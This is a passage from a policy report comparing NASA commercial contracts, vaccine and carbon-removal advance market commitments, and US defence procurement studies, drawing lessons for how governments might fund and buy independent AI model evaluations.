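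NASA had surveyed companies and concluded that they could build landers quickly. The schedules it set left too little room for the technical, staffing and supply problems that followed, which the pandemic made worse. An evaluator that hopes for a government contract has a similar reason to exaggerate how many tests it can run each year. Kim and Mangiuca recommend that agencies check the industry's market estimates as rigorously as they check hardware. The British government's projection of an £18.8 billion assurance market would not pass such a check, because it was published without its workings.

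As problems emerged, NASA became less willing to accept risk. It added reviews that were not in the original orders, and costs rose. It also changed what it wanted delivered. In June 2020 it hired Astrobotic to deliver VIPER, a rover that would look for ice, more than a year before the rover passed its critical design review. By then the rover's mass had changed, so NASA had to alter the order.

Astrobotic's price for delivering NASA's VIPER rover to the Moon rose from $199.5 million to $320.4 million by 2022, and $67.8 million of the increase was for extra tests of the lander. NASA cancelled the rover in 2024, then hired Blue Origin in 2025 to deliver it.

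The fixed price was a poor fit for an unfinished rover, but NASA caused much of the trouble itself, because it was building the rover. An anchor contract for AI evaluations would be even more exposed to changes after signing, because some of the models it covered would not exist yet.

### Spacesuits

In 2022 NASA chose Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace to develop new spacesuits, which the companies would own and NASA would rent. Collins, which already helped maintain the suits in use on the space station, received a $97 million order for their replacements. In June 2024 it agreed with NASA to end the work, saying it could not meet the station's schedule.

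Kim and Mangiuca cite Collins as an example when they warn that a badly structured fixed-price contract can drive a supplier out through cost overruns. That may be what happened, but the reason Collins gave publicly was the schedule, not cost. Few organisations besides NASA need spacesuits, and the lack of other customers cannot have helped.

A fixed price makes the supplier bear overruns only while the supplier stays in the contract. Boeing stayed despite its losses, but a small evaluator that lost $300,000 on each of ten evaluations might have to break the contract or close. After Collins left, NASA had only Axiom, which could not simply take over Collins's designs because Collins owned them. A government could prepare for an evaluator's departure by requiring the evaluator to deposit its tests and records throughout the contract.

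### Space stations

NASA plans to use commercial stations after the International Space Station retires around 2030. In 2021 it signed Space Act Agreements with Blue Origin, Nanoracks and Northrop Grumman to design them. Northrop Grumman dropped out in 2023 and joined Nanoracks's project.

NASA had intended to follow these agreements with fixed-price contracts for certifying the stations and buying services. In August 2025 it decided to sign another round of Space Act Agreements first. It also reduced the minimum requirement from a continuous human presence to four astronauts for a month at a time. In March 2026 it asked companies about an alternative, in which it would buy a core module itself and attach it to the existing station. Companies would add their own modules, which could later separate and fly independently.

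Lower requirements make a station easier to build, but when NASA keeps changing them, companies have a harder time telling investors what it will buy. The design agreements did not commit NASA to buying anything, so the companies faced the same difficulty with investors that Rocketplane Kistler had blamed for its failure in the cargo programme.

The underlying problem is that there may be too few other customers. Rao (2025), in *Public Infrastructure Investments for Space Market Development*, offers a way to work out how many companies such a market can support. If the companies are identical, each one's annual profit is:

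(B − S + M − X) / N + f(S)

B is the agency's budget, and S is the part it spends on infrastructure that all the companies share. M is the industry's income from other customers, X is its total cost before any help, and N is the number of companies. The last term, f(S), is how much the shared infrastructure saves each company. Spending another dollar on it leaves one dollar less for purchases or grants, so each company receives 1/N of a dollar less. With two companies, shared infrastructure is the better support if each dollar spent on it saves each company more than 50 cents.

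For example, suppose two companies each have costs of $1 billion a year and earn $500 million from other customers, and the agency has $1 billion to spend. If it gives each company $500 million, they break even. If it instead spends half the budget on a facility that saves each company $500 million, and divides the rest between them, each makes a profit of $250 million.

Rao then applies the model to space stations, assuming that NASA has $1 billion a year to spend and that all other customers together spend $500 million. Two independent stations would lose a combined $355 million a year, while two that shared a core module would make $154 million. This supports NASA's 2026 alternative, but the result is sensitive to the assumed budget. Rao rounded NASA's expected budget up from about $800 million, and if the missing $200 million came out of purchases, the profit would become a loss of $46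 million. Rao also warns that changes in demand or interest rates could matter more than the design of the programme.

The government could use the same reasoning to reduce the cost of supporting two AI evaluators. In the earlier break-even example, two firms that each had to invest $20 million upfront needed 28 guaranteed public sales between them. If the government spent $8 million on a secure testing facility that saved each firm $8 million, they would need only 12. The government would also get 16 fewer evaluations, so this makes sense only if it does not need all 28.

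### Dependence on SpaceX

NASA hired several companies to avoid relying on one, but it now depends heavily on SpaceX. NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* notes that Northrop Grumman, which bought Orbital, launches its cargo vehicle on SpaceX's Falcon 9. A third cargo supplier, Sierra Space, has been delayed. SpaceX is also the only American company certified to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so a fault in the Falcon 9 could stop both cargo and crew flights.

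Much of this had little to do with contract terms. Orbital's own rocket used a Ukrainian-built first stage and Russian engines, and the supply ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But hiring two suppliers provides limited protection if both rely on the same rocket. Two AI evaluators would have a similar weakness if they used the same test questions or relied on the same developer's goodwill for access.

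Dependence also weakens NASA's bargaining position. In May 2026, NASA said it intended to add six astronaut missions to SpaceX's contract without competition, according to the blog Behind the Black's *NASA practically eliminates any Starliner flights before ISS retires* (2026). The blog's prediction about Starliner may have been premature. In September, NASA said it would add two more Starliner launches, according to Scripps News' *NASA will add two more Starliner launches* (2026), and NASA (2026) announced plans to certify a new rocket for carrying crew.

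Boeing needs NASA to order more missions. By the end of June it had spent $558 million on future missions that NASA had not yet authorised, and it was putting all its space investment into defence, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Focuses Space Investment On Defense Amid Starliner Work*. Keeping a second supplier can therefore require new orders long after the original contract, even when the first supplier is performing well.

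### The industry's advice and the auditors' findings

Kim and Mangiuca recommend that governments promise clear demand over several years, place large orders, support more than one supplier and keep their requirements stable. They also want agencies to employ experts in finance and law as well as engineers. Most of this fits the record, but suppliers would ask for the same things anyway.

Kim and Mangiuca's evidence for large orders is mixed. They report that the average cost of NASA's cargo missions fell by 1.9% a year from 2012 to 2022, and attribute this to economies of scale. In a 2018 audit, however, NASA OIG expected the second round of cargo contracts to cost about 14% more per kilogram than the first. Kim and Mangiuca also acknowledge that research on public-private partnerships in other industries has found both savings and extra costs.

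The clearest disagreement is about oversight. In the report's foreword, the federation's president complains that some agencies sign fixed-price contracts and then manage them as if they were cost-plus, whereas the Starliner investigators found that NASA had supervised too little. Both can be right, because adding a review after signing raises the supplier's costs, while skipping one may leave a dangerous fault undiscovered. The government can reduce both risks by deciding before it signs which records and tests it will examine, and including the cost of that access in the price. It should examine more when a mistake could do more harm, so a test of whether an AI model will help with biological weapons needs closer checking than a test of a customer service chatbot.

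Kim and Mangiuca also advise agencies not to develop capabilities that compete with their suppliers, which would reassure investors. Isaacman drew a different lesson from NASA's experience. In February 2026 he called for a stronger in-house workforce to correct the agency's "over-reliance on outsourced engineering and staffing". A government that followed Kim and Mangiuca's advice on AI evaluation would risk losing the in-house testers it needs to check its suppliers.

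## Advance market commitments in vaccines and carbon removal

In several of NASA's later programmes, companies had to invest before they knew how much NASA would buy. An advance market commitment sets the price, the specification and the total budget before suppliers expand. Donors have used one to buy a vaccine for poor countries, and a group of technology companies is using another to buy carbon removal, which is also hard to verify.

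### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for those countries and did not cover all the strains found there. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to change this. The scheme started in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, and covered 73 of them.

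Gavi's *How it works* sets out the steps:

1. The donors paid their grants to the World Bank, which set the money aside for the scheme.
2. A "target product profile" stated the minimum technical criteria for a vaccine. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met them.
3. Gavi forecast demand 15 years ahead, and UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, invited offers.
4. Each manufacturer committed to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
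5. In return, it could claim a share of the fund equal to its share of the target, 200 million doses a year. A firm that offered 50 million doses could claim a quarter of the fund, or $375 million.
6. The fund paid this out as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the firm's doses.

A firm could sign a contract before the committee approved its vaccine, but the contract remained provisional until approval. GSK and Pfizer both signed in March 2010. The committee approved GSK's vaccine in April and Pfizer's in August.

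The scheme guaranteed the price more firmly than the quantity. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists standard purchase commitments of only 20%, 15% and 10% in the first three years of a contract. In 2013 Gavi gave Pfizer a financial guarantee equivalent to 80% of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015. In exchange, Pfizer lowered its long-term price from $3.50 to $3.40, and then to $3.30 from 2014. A supplier of AI evaluations might also accept a lower price for a firmer purchase commitment.

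### The payment for one batch

GSK's first contract was for 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 300 million in total. The yearly supply was 15% of the annual target, so GSK could claim $225 million from the fund. That covered the subsidy of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million doses, or 21% of the contract.

The table shows who would pay for 10 million doses at the original price if recipient countries contributed $0.20 a dose, the figure Kremer and colleagues use.

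| Payer | Early batch, with subsidy | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| The $1.5 billion fund | $35 million | – |
| Gavi's ordinary budget | $33 million | $33 million |
| Recipient countries | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $70 million | $35 million |

If the price had stayed at $3.50, GSK would have received $1.275 billion over the whole contract, an average of $4.25 a dose. The subsidy came early, when GSK most needed to recover the cost of its factory.

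### Coverage and lives saved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were distributing the vaccine and receiving enough doses to immunise more than 50 million children a year. Almost half of the children in the eligible countries were covered by 2018, a higher proportion than in the rest of the world. The main gap was India, which started only in 2017, in just five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. At the original prices, it saved a year of healthy life for about $83.

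These figures show that the vaccine was worth buying, but not how much the commitment contributed. Gavi might have bought the vaccine without it, perhaps later or at a different price. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, so they compare the vaccine with one for rotavirus. Gavi supported purchases of both over a similar period, but the rotavirus vaccine had no advance commitment.

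Researchers compared pneumococcal vaccine, which had an advance market commitment, with rotavirus vaccine, which did not. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide, and tracked the ratio from the year the vaccine was introduced. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had followed the slower rotavirus path, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, which suggests that the commitment helped to expand supply.

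But this comparison covers only two vaccines, and it was made by economists who helped design the commitment. They gave reasons for excluding the other vaccines introduced around that time, such as that some were old products. The ratio can also rise because other countries are slow to adopt a vaccine. An evaluation published by Gavi found that the commitment sped up adoption, but added that demand might have been high without it because the disease was so serious.

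### The critics and the replies

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) made the most detailed case against the scheme. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) credits it with increasing supply but argues that it failed to speed up research, an official aim. The first suppliers had started developing their vaccines before the commitment existed, and Kremer and colleagues agree that the vaccines were already in late-stage trials. The scheme therefore provides good evidence about expanding the supply of a known product, but little about whether a promised purchase can lead to a new one. It is more relevant to expanding the supply of standard AI tests than to inventing the deeper audits that nobody can yet perform.

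MSF's second complaint is that most of the money went to two large companies:

| Company | First contract | Share of the fund | Lowest long-term price per dose by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 2010 | $697.5 million | $2.90 |
| GSK | 2010 | $540 million | $3.05 |
| Serum Institute of India | 2020 | $75 million | $2.00 |

Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund between them. UNICEF had tried to leave room for competitors by holding back 70% of the money after the first round of contracts, but the Serum Institute's vaccine didn't qualify until 2019, when little of the money was left. Its vaccine was more than 30% cheaper than the previous lowest-priced one, and SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (April 2026) still listed a $2 vaccine for low- and middle-income countries.

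Kremer and colleagues think the reserved money may have helped attract the Serum Institute, although it also received substantial push funding. They expect its main benefit to be lower prices outside the scheme and after it ends. They also acknowledge that awarding contracts faster might have produced greater health benefits. Reserving money for future suppliers can leave current customers without enough supply.

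Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. MSF reports that the shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and that an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. GSK and Pfizer had expanded capacity only enough to meet their contracts, which were based on Gavi forecasts that were too low. Similarly, a government that orders 20 AI evaluations a year should not expect an evaluator to hire enough staff for 40.

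The third dispute is about price. MSF argues that the scheme's designers knew too little about production costs and agreed to pay too much. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a firm would accept, which may be well above its production cost. A firm might refuse a low price because richer countries would then demand low prices too.

They also calculate how much risk of losing the companies would have been worth taking for a lower price. In their model, each dose saves about 0.063 years of healthy life. If other health programmes could save a year of healthy life for $1,638, cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would free $1.50 per dose, enough to save about 0.0009 years elsewhere. If the cut drove the companies away, each lost dose would mean a net loss of about 0.061 years, after allowing for other uses of the money. The lower price is worthwhile only if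 the chance of losing the companies is below about 1.5%. If other programmes could save a year for $150, that threshold rises to 25%.

This supports a generous price but does not show that $3.50 was necessary. Both companies kept supplying at lower prices, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have joined for less. MSF's proposed remedy is to require suppliers to disclose their costs. This would suit AI evaluation because a government could check staff time and computing bills fairly easily.

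Gavi's defence was mostly about speed. In a 2016 statement that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy republished, Gavi said that children in developing countries had historically waited more than a decade for new vaccines, but received these vaccines within a year.

### Covid-19: paying before anyone knows what works

The pneumococcal fund paid its subsidy only on vaccines that had passed review, so companies had to finance their factories themselves. In 2020 many governments decided they could not wait that long. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid several companies to prepare factories and make Covid-19 vaccines while trials were still running, accepting that some of the money would be wasted. Novavax, for example, won a $1.6 billion contract in July 2020, but American regulators did not authorise its vaccine until two years later.

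Pfizer's contract was closer to a normal advance commitment. The government promised to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer could finance the work itself, although its German partner, BioNTech, also had a government grant. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) treats parts of Warp Speed as similar to an advance market commitment, and concludes that such commitments are promising but need other measures alongside them.

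Suppose a vaccine factory costs $100 million and the vaccine has a 30% chance of working. A government that waits for the trial results spends $30 million on average, because it builds the factory only if the vaccine works. A government that builds immediately spends $100 million, so it pays $70 million more on average to save time. Paying early is worthwhile if having a successful vaccine sooner is worth more than about $233 million ($70 million divided by 30%), which it easily could be in a pandemic.

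The same reasoning applies to a secure facility for testing AI models. If dangerous models may arrive before an evaluator can prove its methods, the government may do better to pay for the facility first. It should try to keep ownership of the building and equipment, because it would lose less from a failure if another evaluator could take them over.

Poorer countries had a harder time buying Covid-19 vaccines. COVAX, an international scheme that pooled countries' purchases, included a donor-funded commitment to buy vaccines for 92 lower-income economies. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Rich governments had placed large orders directly with manufacturers, often before COVAX could. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021. COVAX had delivered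 almost two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but many had arrived after the period of greatest need.

COVAX also had management problems. Gavi's *Evaluation of the COVAX Facility, AMC and COVAX Pillar delivery efforts* mentions recruitment delays and staff whose skills did not match their jobs. A government department that had to set up an AI evaluation programme quickly could have the same problems.

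Pooling demand did not give COVAX priority over buyers who had ordered earlier. A government that hires an AI evaluator could also have to wait, because developers may want the same few specialists just before a major release. An anchor contract should therefore reserve a set amount of staff time for the government and penalize the evaluator for giving that time to another customer.

### Frontier's carbon-removal purchases

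Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for example underground or in rock. Companies that want to offset their emissions can pay for it, but most of the benefit goes to everyone else, so natural demand is weak. In 2022 Stripe (a payments company), Google and several other companies launched Frontier, an advance market commitment to buy $1 billion of permanent carbon removal by 2030. Frontier is a company that Stripe owns, and its staff choose suppliers and arrange purchases for the buyers.

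In June 2026 Frontier's buyers committed another $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) lists Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and the AI company Anthropic as participants.

Frontier buys carbon removal in two ways. It pays early-stage companies upfront for small amounts of removal, usually spending $250,000 to $1.5 million. With more mature companies it signs "offtake" agreements, usually worth $10 million to $50 million, which pay an agreed price if and when the company delivers. One of these is with Planetary, which adds alkaline minerals to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Frontier's buyers agreed to pay Planetary $31.3 million to remove about 115,000 tonnes by 2030, or about $272 a tonne (Frontier, 2025).

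The small purchases also help Frontier choose suppliers for the large ones. By 2024, four of the first seven companies to win offtakes had already sold small amounts to Frontier or Stripe, according to Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal*. NASA similarly watched companies pass development milestones before it signed contracts for cargo deliveries.

Frontier's *Annual update 2024* says that Frontier was the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies it had paid upfront, and the first offtake buyer for nine of 11 companies. Nobody knows how many of these companies would have found another buyer, but few other buyers were willing to be the first to buy.

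Deliveries have been slow, though they are now increasing quickly:

| Date | Tonnes contracted | Tonnes delivered | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Almost 600,000 | 1,716 | 0.3% |
| November 2025 | About 1,592,000 | About 28,000 | 1.8% |
| October 2026 | 1,835,427 | 91,837 | 5.0% |

The last row comes from Frontier's *Progress* page, which also reports that the contracts are worth $679 million. That is an average of $370 a tonne, while Frontier looks for technologies that could eventually cost less than $100. The share delivered is low partly because many of the contracts run for years. But Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) acknowledges that many suppliers were late or fell short of their contracts. The reasons included equipment that worked less well at a larger scale, waits for underground storage, and delays in verifying results.

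Some carbon removal companies have closed. Running Tide, which had sold ocean-based removal to Stripe, Shopify and Microsoft, shut down in 2024, and its chief executive blamed a lack of demand. Payment on delivery protects buyers when a supplier closes, but it does not keep the supplier in business.

### How buyers check a tonne of carbon

Nobody can see whether a tonne of carbon dioxide has left the air. Some removal methods are fairly easy to measure because the gas passes through a pipe on its way to storage. Methods that take place in the open are harder to measure. When a company spreads crushed rock on farmland, the rock reacts with carbon dioxide over time, and scientists estimate the effect from soil samples and models. Estimating the effect of adding minerals to the ocean requires models of how seawater mixes and absorbs gas.

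Each offtake agreement describes what the supplier will do, including its materials and energy source. Buyers have to pay only for tonnes that match this description, as Frontier explains in its notes on a template contract.

Outside organisations then check the amount removed. According to Frontier's *Approved credit issuers & protocols for offtakes*, the supplier must use an approved "credit issuer", an organisation that certifies each tonne and records who owns it. By March 2026 Frontier had reviewed seven issuers and approved four. The supplier must also follow one of the issuer's protocols (rules for measuring removal by a particular method) that Frontier and outside scientists have reviewed.

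Frontier's rules try to limit conflicts of interest among both credit issuers and the verifiers who inspect suppliers' evidence. Issuers should not sell credits themselves, develop removal projects or charge fees that rise with the number of tonnes they certify. Isometric and Puro, the two issuers that Frontier describes in most detail, assign verifiers to suppliers independently and rotate them regularly. This prevents suppliers from choosing a lenient verifier, though they can still choose an issuer from the approved list.

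Issuers must also show that they could survive financially after a project ends, and have a plan in case they fail. These rules would be useful for AI evaluators too, because their clients may need the test records years later.

Frontier says that no independent registries or protocols for permanent carbon removal existed in 2022. The field has therefore built a system of checks in about four years without waiting for a regulator. But deliveries are still small, so the system has not yet been tested under difficult conditions. Slow verification is also expensive for suppliers, who are not paid until it is finished.

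### Dependence on Microsoft

Frontier is much smaller than Microsoft's own programme. In June 2026, CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that companies had bought 49 million carbon-removal credits for about $12 billion. Microsoft had bought about 37 million, or 75%. ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases* put Microsoft's share of the 2025 market even higher, at about 90%.

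In April 2026 Microsoft staff started telling suppliers that carbon removal purchases were on hold. Bloomberg Government's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that Microsoft had shelved contracts it was negotiating with at least three developers. At least one other developer was also advised to check its existing contracts in case Microsoft tried to end them. Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the pause to ESG Today. *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (Servan, 2026) reported that in June Microsoft agreed to buy almost 37,000 tonnes from the Indian company Alt Carbon. That is about a thousandth of what it had already bought.

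No other buyer is close to replacing Microsoft, though the Carbon Business Council, an industry group, described the possible pause as a sign of a maturing market, according to S&P Global. Frontier, the second largest buyer, had bought about 1.8 million tonnes. The US government has delayed its own purchasing programme (Schumer, 2026, *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*). On 2 December 2026 the European Commission announced that a new buyers' club had signed or planned purchases worth more than €120 million in 13 projects. This helps, but it is about 1% of what companies have spent so far.

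Microsoft never promised to keep buying, so suppliers that treated it as an anchor customer were taking a risk. A government could damage an AI assurance industry in the same way by buying heavily for three years and then changing its priorities. Compensation for cancelled orders would cover only work already under contract, so evaluators would also need to know well in advance whether the government planned to order more.

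In response to weak demand, Frontier now plans to spend most of its new money on about 10 to 15 large deals in places where governments have passed, or are likely to pass, laws that would fund carbon removal after its contracts expire. This resembles the condition in US space law that a venture must be able to survive without permanent government support, except that here companies buy first and expect governments to take over. A government buying AI evaluations could similarly ask each bidder who would pay for its work after the contract ended, and which laws or customers that depended on.

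### What carries over to AI evaluation

Reserving money for later suppliers should work for AI evaluation, because methods change quickly and the best evaluator in three years may not exist yet. But the Serum Institute needed development funding as well as a chance to sell, so the government would probably have to give new evaluators some development funding too.

The long-term price ceiling is harder to copy in AI assurance. A vaccine maker spends much of its money on the factory and can then produce doses cheaply for years. Automated tests have similar economics because they cost a lot to write and little to run. But an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour takes weeks of expert work on every new model. If salaries rose while the price stayed fixed, an evaluator would be tempted to assign fewer people.

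The vaccine scheme could also rely on existing quality checks. Companies had run clinical trials, WHO reviewed the vaccines, and the committee compared them with a written profile. No regulator certifies AI evaluations this way, so Frontier's system of approved protocols and independently assigned verifiers is the better model. It would work best for tests that a second team can repeat, such as checking whether a model can break into a particular computer system.

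For other evaluations, a protocol would only show that the evaluator had done what it promised. Carbon verifiers may disagree about how many tonnes a field has absorbed, but they agree on what to measure. AI evaluators often have to look for dangers nobody has described yet, so a model can pass every agreed test and still be dangerous.

Specifications also go out of date much faster for AI tests than for vaccines. GSK's 2010 contract could require the same vaccine for ten years. A test written for this year's AI models might be too easy for next year's or measure a danger that no longer matters.

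Frontier deals with a slower version of this problem by approving specific versions of each protocol. In July 2026 it approved a new version of Isometric's protocol for spreading crushed rock on farmland, 18 months after it first approved the protocol. An AI contract could guarantee the number of evaluations and the price, and let an independent panel update the tests every few months. The contract would need to limit how much extra work an update could add, or set a price for that work in advance. This would suit evaluators whose main cost is staff, because people can learn new tests. An evaluator that had built expensive equipment for one kind of test would still bear the risk that the panel dropped that test.

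The government would also have to decide how much to charge departments for evaluations. Kremer and colleagues calculate that an increase of less than 5% in the number of doses used would have been enough to justify making the vaccine free to recipient countries, even if other programmes could save a year of healthy life for $150. By that reasoning, a government could offer departments well-understood AI tests for free and require the small payment that guards against worthless products only for newer tests.

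## Studies of defence procurement reform

The vaccine and carbon-removal schemes had no control group, so nobody can say exactly how much the promised purchases achieved. The US Air Force's competitions for small companies came closer to an experiment, because the Air Force funded proposals in order of score until the money ran out. Economists can therefore compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost.

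### Narrow winners and narrow losers

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of competition that the Air Force ran side by side from 2018. In conventional topics, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. Open topics let companies propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. A conventional award paid about $150,000 for nine months of work. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months, and the company delivered a research report at the end. Winners of either could apply for a second award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

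Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how far down the ranking the awards went. If the money ran out after the 40th proposal, the 40th and 41st companies were probably about equally promising, but only one got an award. If winners near the cutoff did better afterwards than losers near it, the award is the likely reason. The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards. Howell and colleagues followed them until early 2023, and found no sign that officials had moved favoured companies above the cutoff.

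| Outcome after the competition | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the small-business programme | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| More small-business awards | No effect | Large increase, but weak evidence |

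About one in six companies in the sample later won a military contract outside the programme, so an increase of 11.4 percentage points is large, although the estimate is imprecise. It implies that the Air Force made about nine open awards for each additional company that won such a contract. At $50,000 per award, that is roughly $440,000 per additional company, not counting any second awards.

Conventional awards seemed mainly to help companies win more of them. Pentagon officials already worried about "SBIR mills" (after the programme's initials), companies that live on a series of small research awards and never sell a product. An AI assurance programme that paid for one research report after another could produce the same kind of company.

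Open topics attracted younger companies, but that does not seem to explain the result. Among 507 companies that had applied for a conventional award before trying an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional topics with looser wording also led to more patents than tightly worded ones.

Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked because companies could show the Air Force something it did not know it needed, then use its interest to persuade investors that large orders might follow. They give the example of Anduril, a weapons start-up whose first federal contract, they say, was an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023, it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. In June 2026, the Air Force ordered production of Anduril's uncrewed combat aircraft (Smith, 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air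 Force CCA Production Contracts*). But Anduril already had venture capital, so it might have succeeded without the award.

One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, and another was an unpaid government employee during the study. But officials scored the proposals before anyone knew how the companies would fare, which limits the room for bias.

### What the results mean for AI evaluators

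None of the study's outcomes measures whether a product worked. A later military contract shows that somebody in the Pentagon wanted to buy from the company, possibly a different product. An evaluator could count as a success by these measures if it won contracts and investment, even if it missed dangerous behaviour in the models it tested. Venture capital is also an awkward goal for AI assurance, because non-profit evaluators cannot sell shares and investors in a commercial evaluator would probably want it to win business from AI developers.

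The study did not test a guaranteed purchase either. Winning an award only improved a company's chance of selling to the world's largest funder of research and development. A department with a few million pounds to spend on AI evaluations could not offer investors the prospect of comparable sales, so a small award from it might attract much less private money. However, the effect of an open award was larger among companies outside aerospace and defence, which suggests that the approach can work outside those industries.

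Open awards worked partly because they had no detailed specification, but an anchor contract needs one so that the government knows when to pay. A government could use open awards to find new ways of testing AI, then write specifications for the promising ones and buy those tests in volume. Extra development money may add little by itself. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning the larger second award, although the hope of one may have helped companies raise money after the first.

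### How often prototypes reach production

The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to bring in commercial technology. The unit publishes a problem, and companies reply with proposals, usually no longer than five pages or 15 slides. The winners build prototypes under other transaction agreements. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production without another competition.

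According to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the unit made 450 prototype awards from fiscal year 2016 to 2023, worth about $1.7 billion, and 62 of them led to production. The unit reports a success rate of 51%, although 62 is 14% of 450. The rates differ mainly because the unit counts projects with at least one finished prototype, and it may pay several companies to try different approaches on the same project. If four companies build prototypes and the Navy buys one, the project counts as a success, but the other three companies have no orders. The 14% figure is too low, because some of the 450 prototypes were unfinished, but it is closer than 51% to the odds that a company faces.

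The unit's director told Congress that the rate had risen to 56% by the end of fiscal 2024 (Beck 2025, *Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck*). His definition counts production or service contracts of any size with the US government, so the rate could include orders too small to keep a supplier in business. The unit also moved few products into use each year: 17 in fiscal 2022 and 10 in 2023, according to Defense Daily, and 13 in 2024.

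The unit's main selling point was speed, but 85% of its awards took longer than its target of 60 to 90 days from receiving a proposal, and GAO put the average at about 172 days. The unit had set no consistent target for how many prototypes should reach production, so GAO could not judge whether 62 was a good result.

The record is less complete for the Pentagon as a whole. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the department committed more than $16 billion to prototypes under these agreements in fiscal 2024, but only $2 billion to production. The Pentagon often switches to an ordinary contract for production, so the gap does not mean that most prototypes failed. But the department does not systematically track those contracts. When staff compiled a list by hand for Congress, they reported 48 ordinary production contracts that had followed prototypes. GAO checked the list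 and found that only seven fit that description. The department spent $56 billion on prototypes over four years and could not say how many had led to something that soldiers use.

GAO also looked at 18 weapons projects in detail:

| Route from prototype to use | Projects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contracts for further development, then production | 10 |
| Production without a new competition | 2 |
| Repeated prototypes, with no separate production stage | 2 |
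| Undecided, or cancelled | 4 |

Officials liked the flexible agreements for prototypes because they could define the work together with the supplier. They preferred ordinary contracts for production because those contracts gave them more information about the supplier's costs. NASA similarly switched from flexible agreements to ordinary contracts when it moved from developing its cargo vehicles to buying deliveries. The cancelled project, an army howitzer, failed because its gun could not withstand repeated firing, a problem that no form of contract would have fixed.

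Flexible agreements are supposed to attract new suppliers, but the Pentagon cannot tell how well they do this. About 94% of the money went to agreements in which at least one non-traditional supplier played a significant part. The Pentagon does not know how much of it those suppliers received, since some were subcontractors to large defence companies. A government that wants to build an AI assurance industry will need to record from the start which firms do the work, what they earn and who buys from them next, so that it can tell whether the policy worked.

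### Why successful pilots stall

Officials at the Defense Innovation Unit told GAO that a military programme may like a prototype but struggle to find long-term funding for it. The unit cannot simply pay for production itself, since its partners in the armed forces provided more than 90% of the money even for prototypes.

The difficulty comes from how the Pentagon budgets. An office can often pay for a pilot out of existing research money, but buying the product for years requires funding in a later budget. The armed forces start planning a budget about two years before the money arrives, and Congress then has to approve it. If nobody asked for production money before the pilot began, the supplier may have to wait through that process after proving that its product works. For one undersea drone, two companies finished their prototypes in 2019, but the Navy did not sign a production contract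 with either until 2023.

The wait can ruin a small firm. An AI evaluator with 20 staff, each costing $300,000 a year, would spend $12 million keeping its team together for two years. The Defense Innovation Unit explained in a memo on its 2022 results that investors want recurring revenue instead of "one-time grants with little opportunity to scale", and that they treat production contracts as the real sign that the Pentagon is serious. Investors in Rocketplane Kistler had worried about the same thing.

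The Pentagon has tried several ways to close the gap. The unit now requires every project to have a partner that could buy the product in quantity. In 2024, Congress gave the unit flexible money to cover the wait, and the unit used $15 million of it to help the Army buy small drones. The Army went from the idea to the first deliveries in six months while it planned the later funding. Another fund pays for small companies' first production runs. In 2025, it chose five companies to receive $30 million to $42 million each, according to the Pentagon's research and engineering office (OUSD R&E, 2025).

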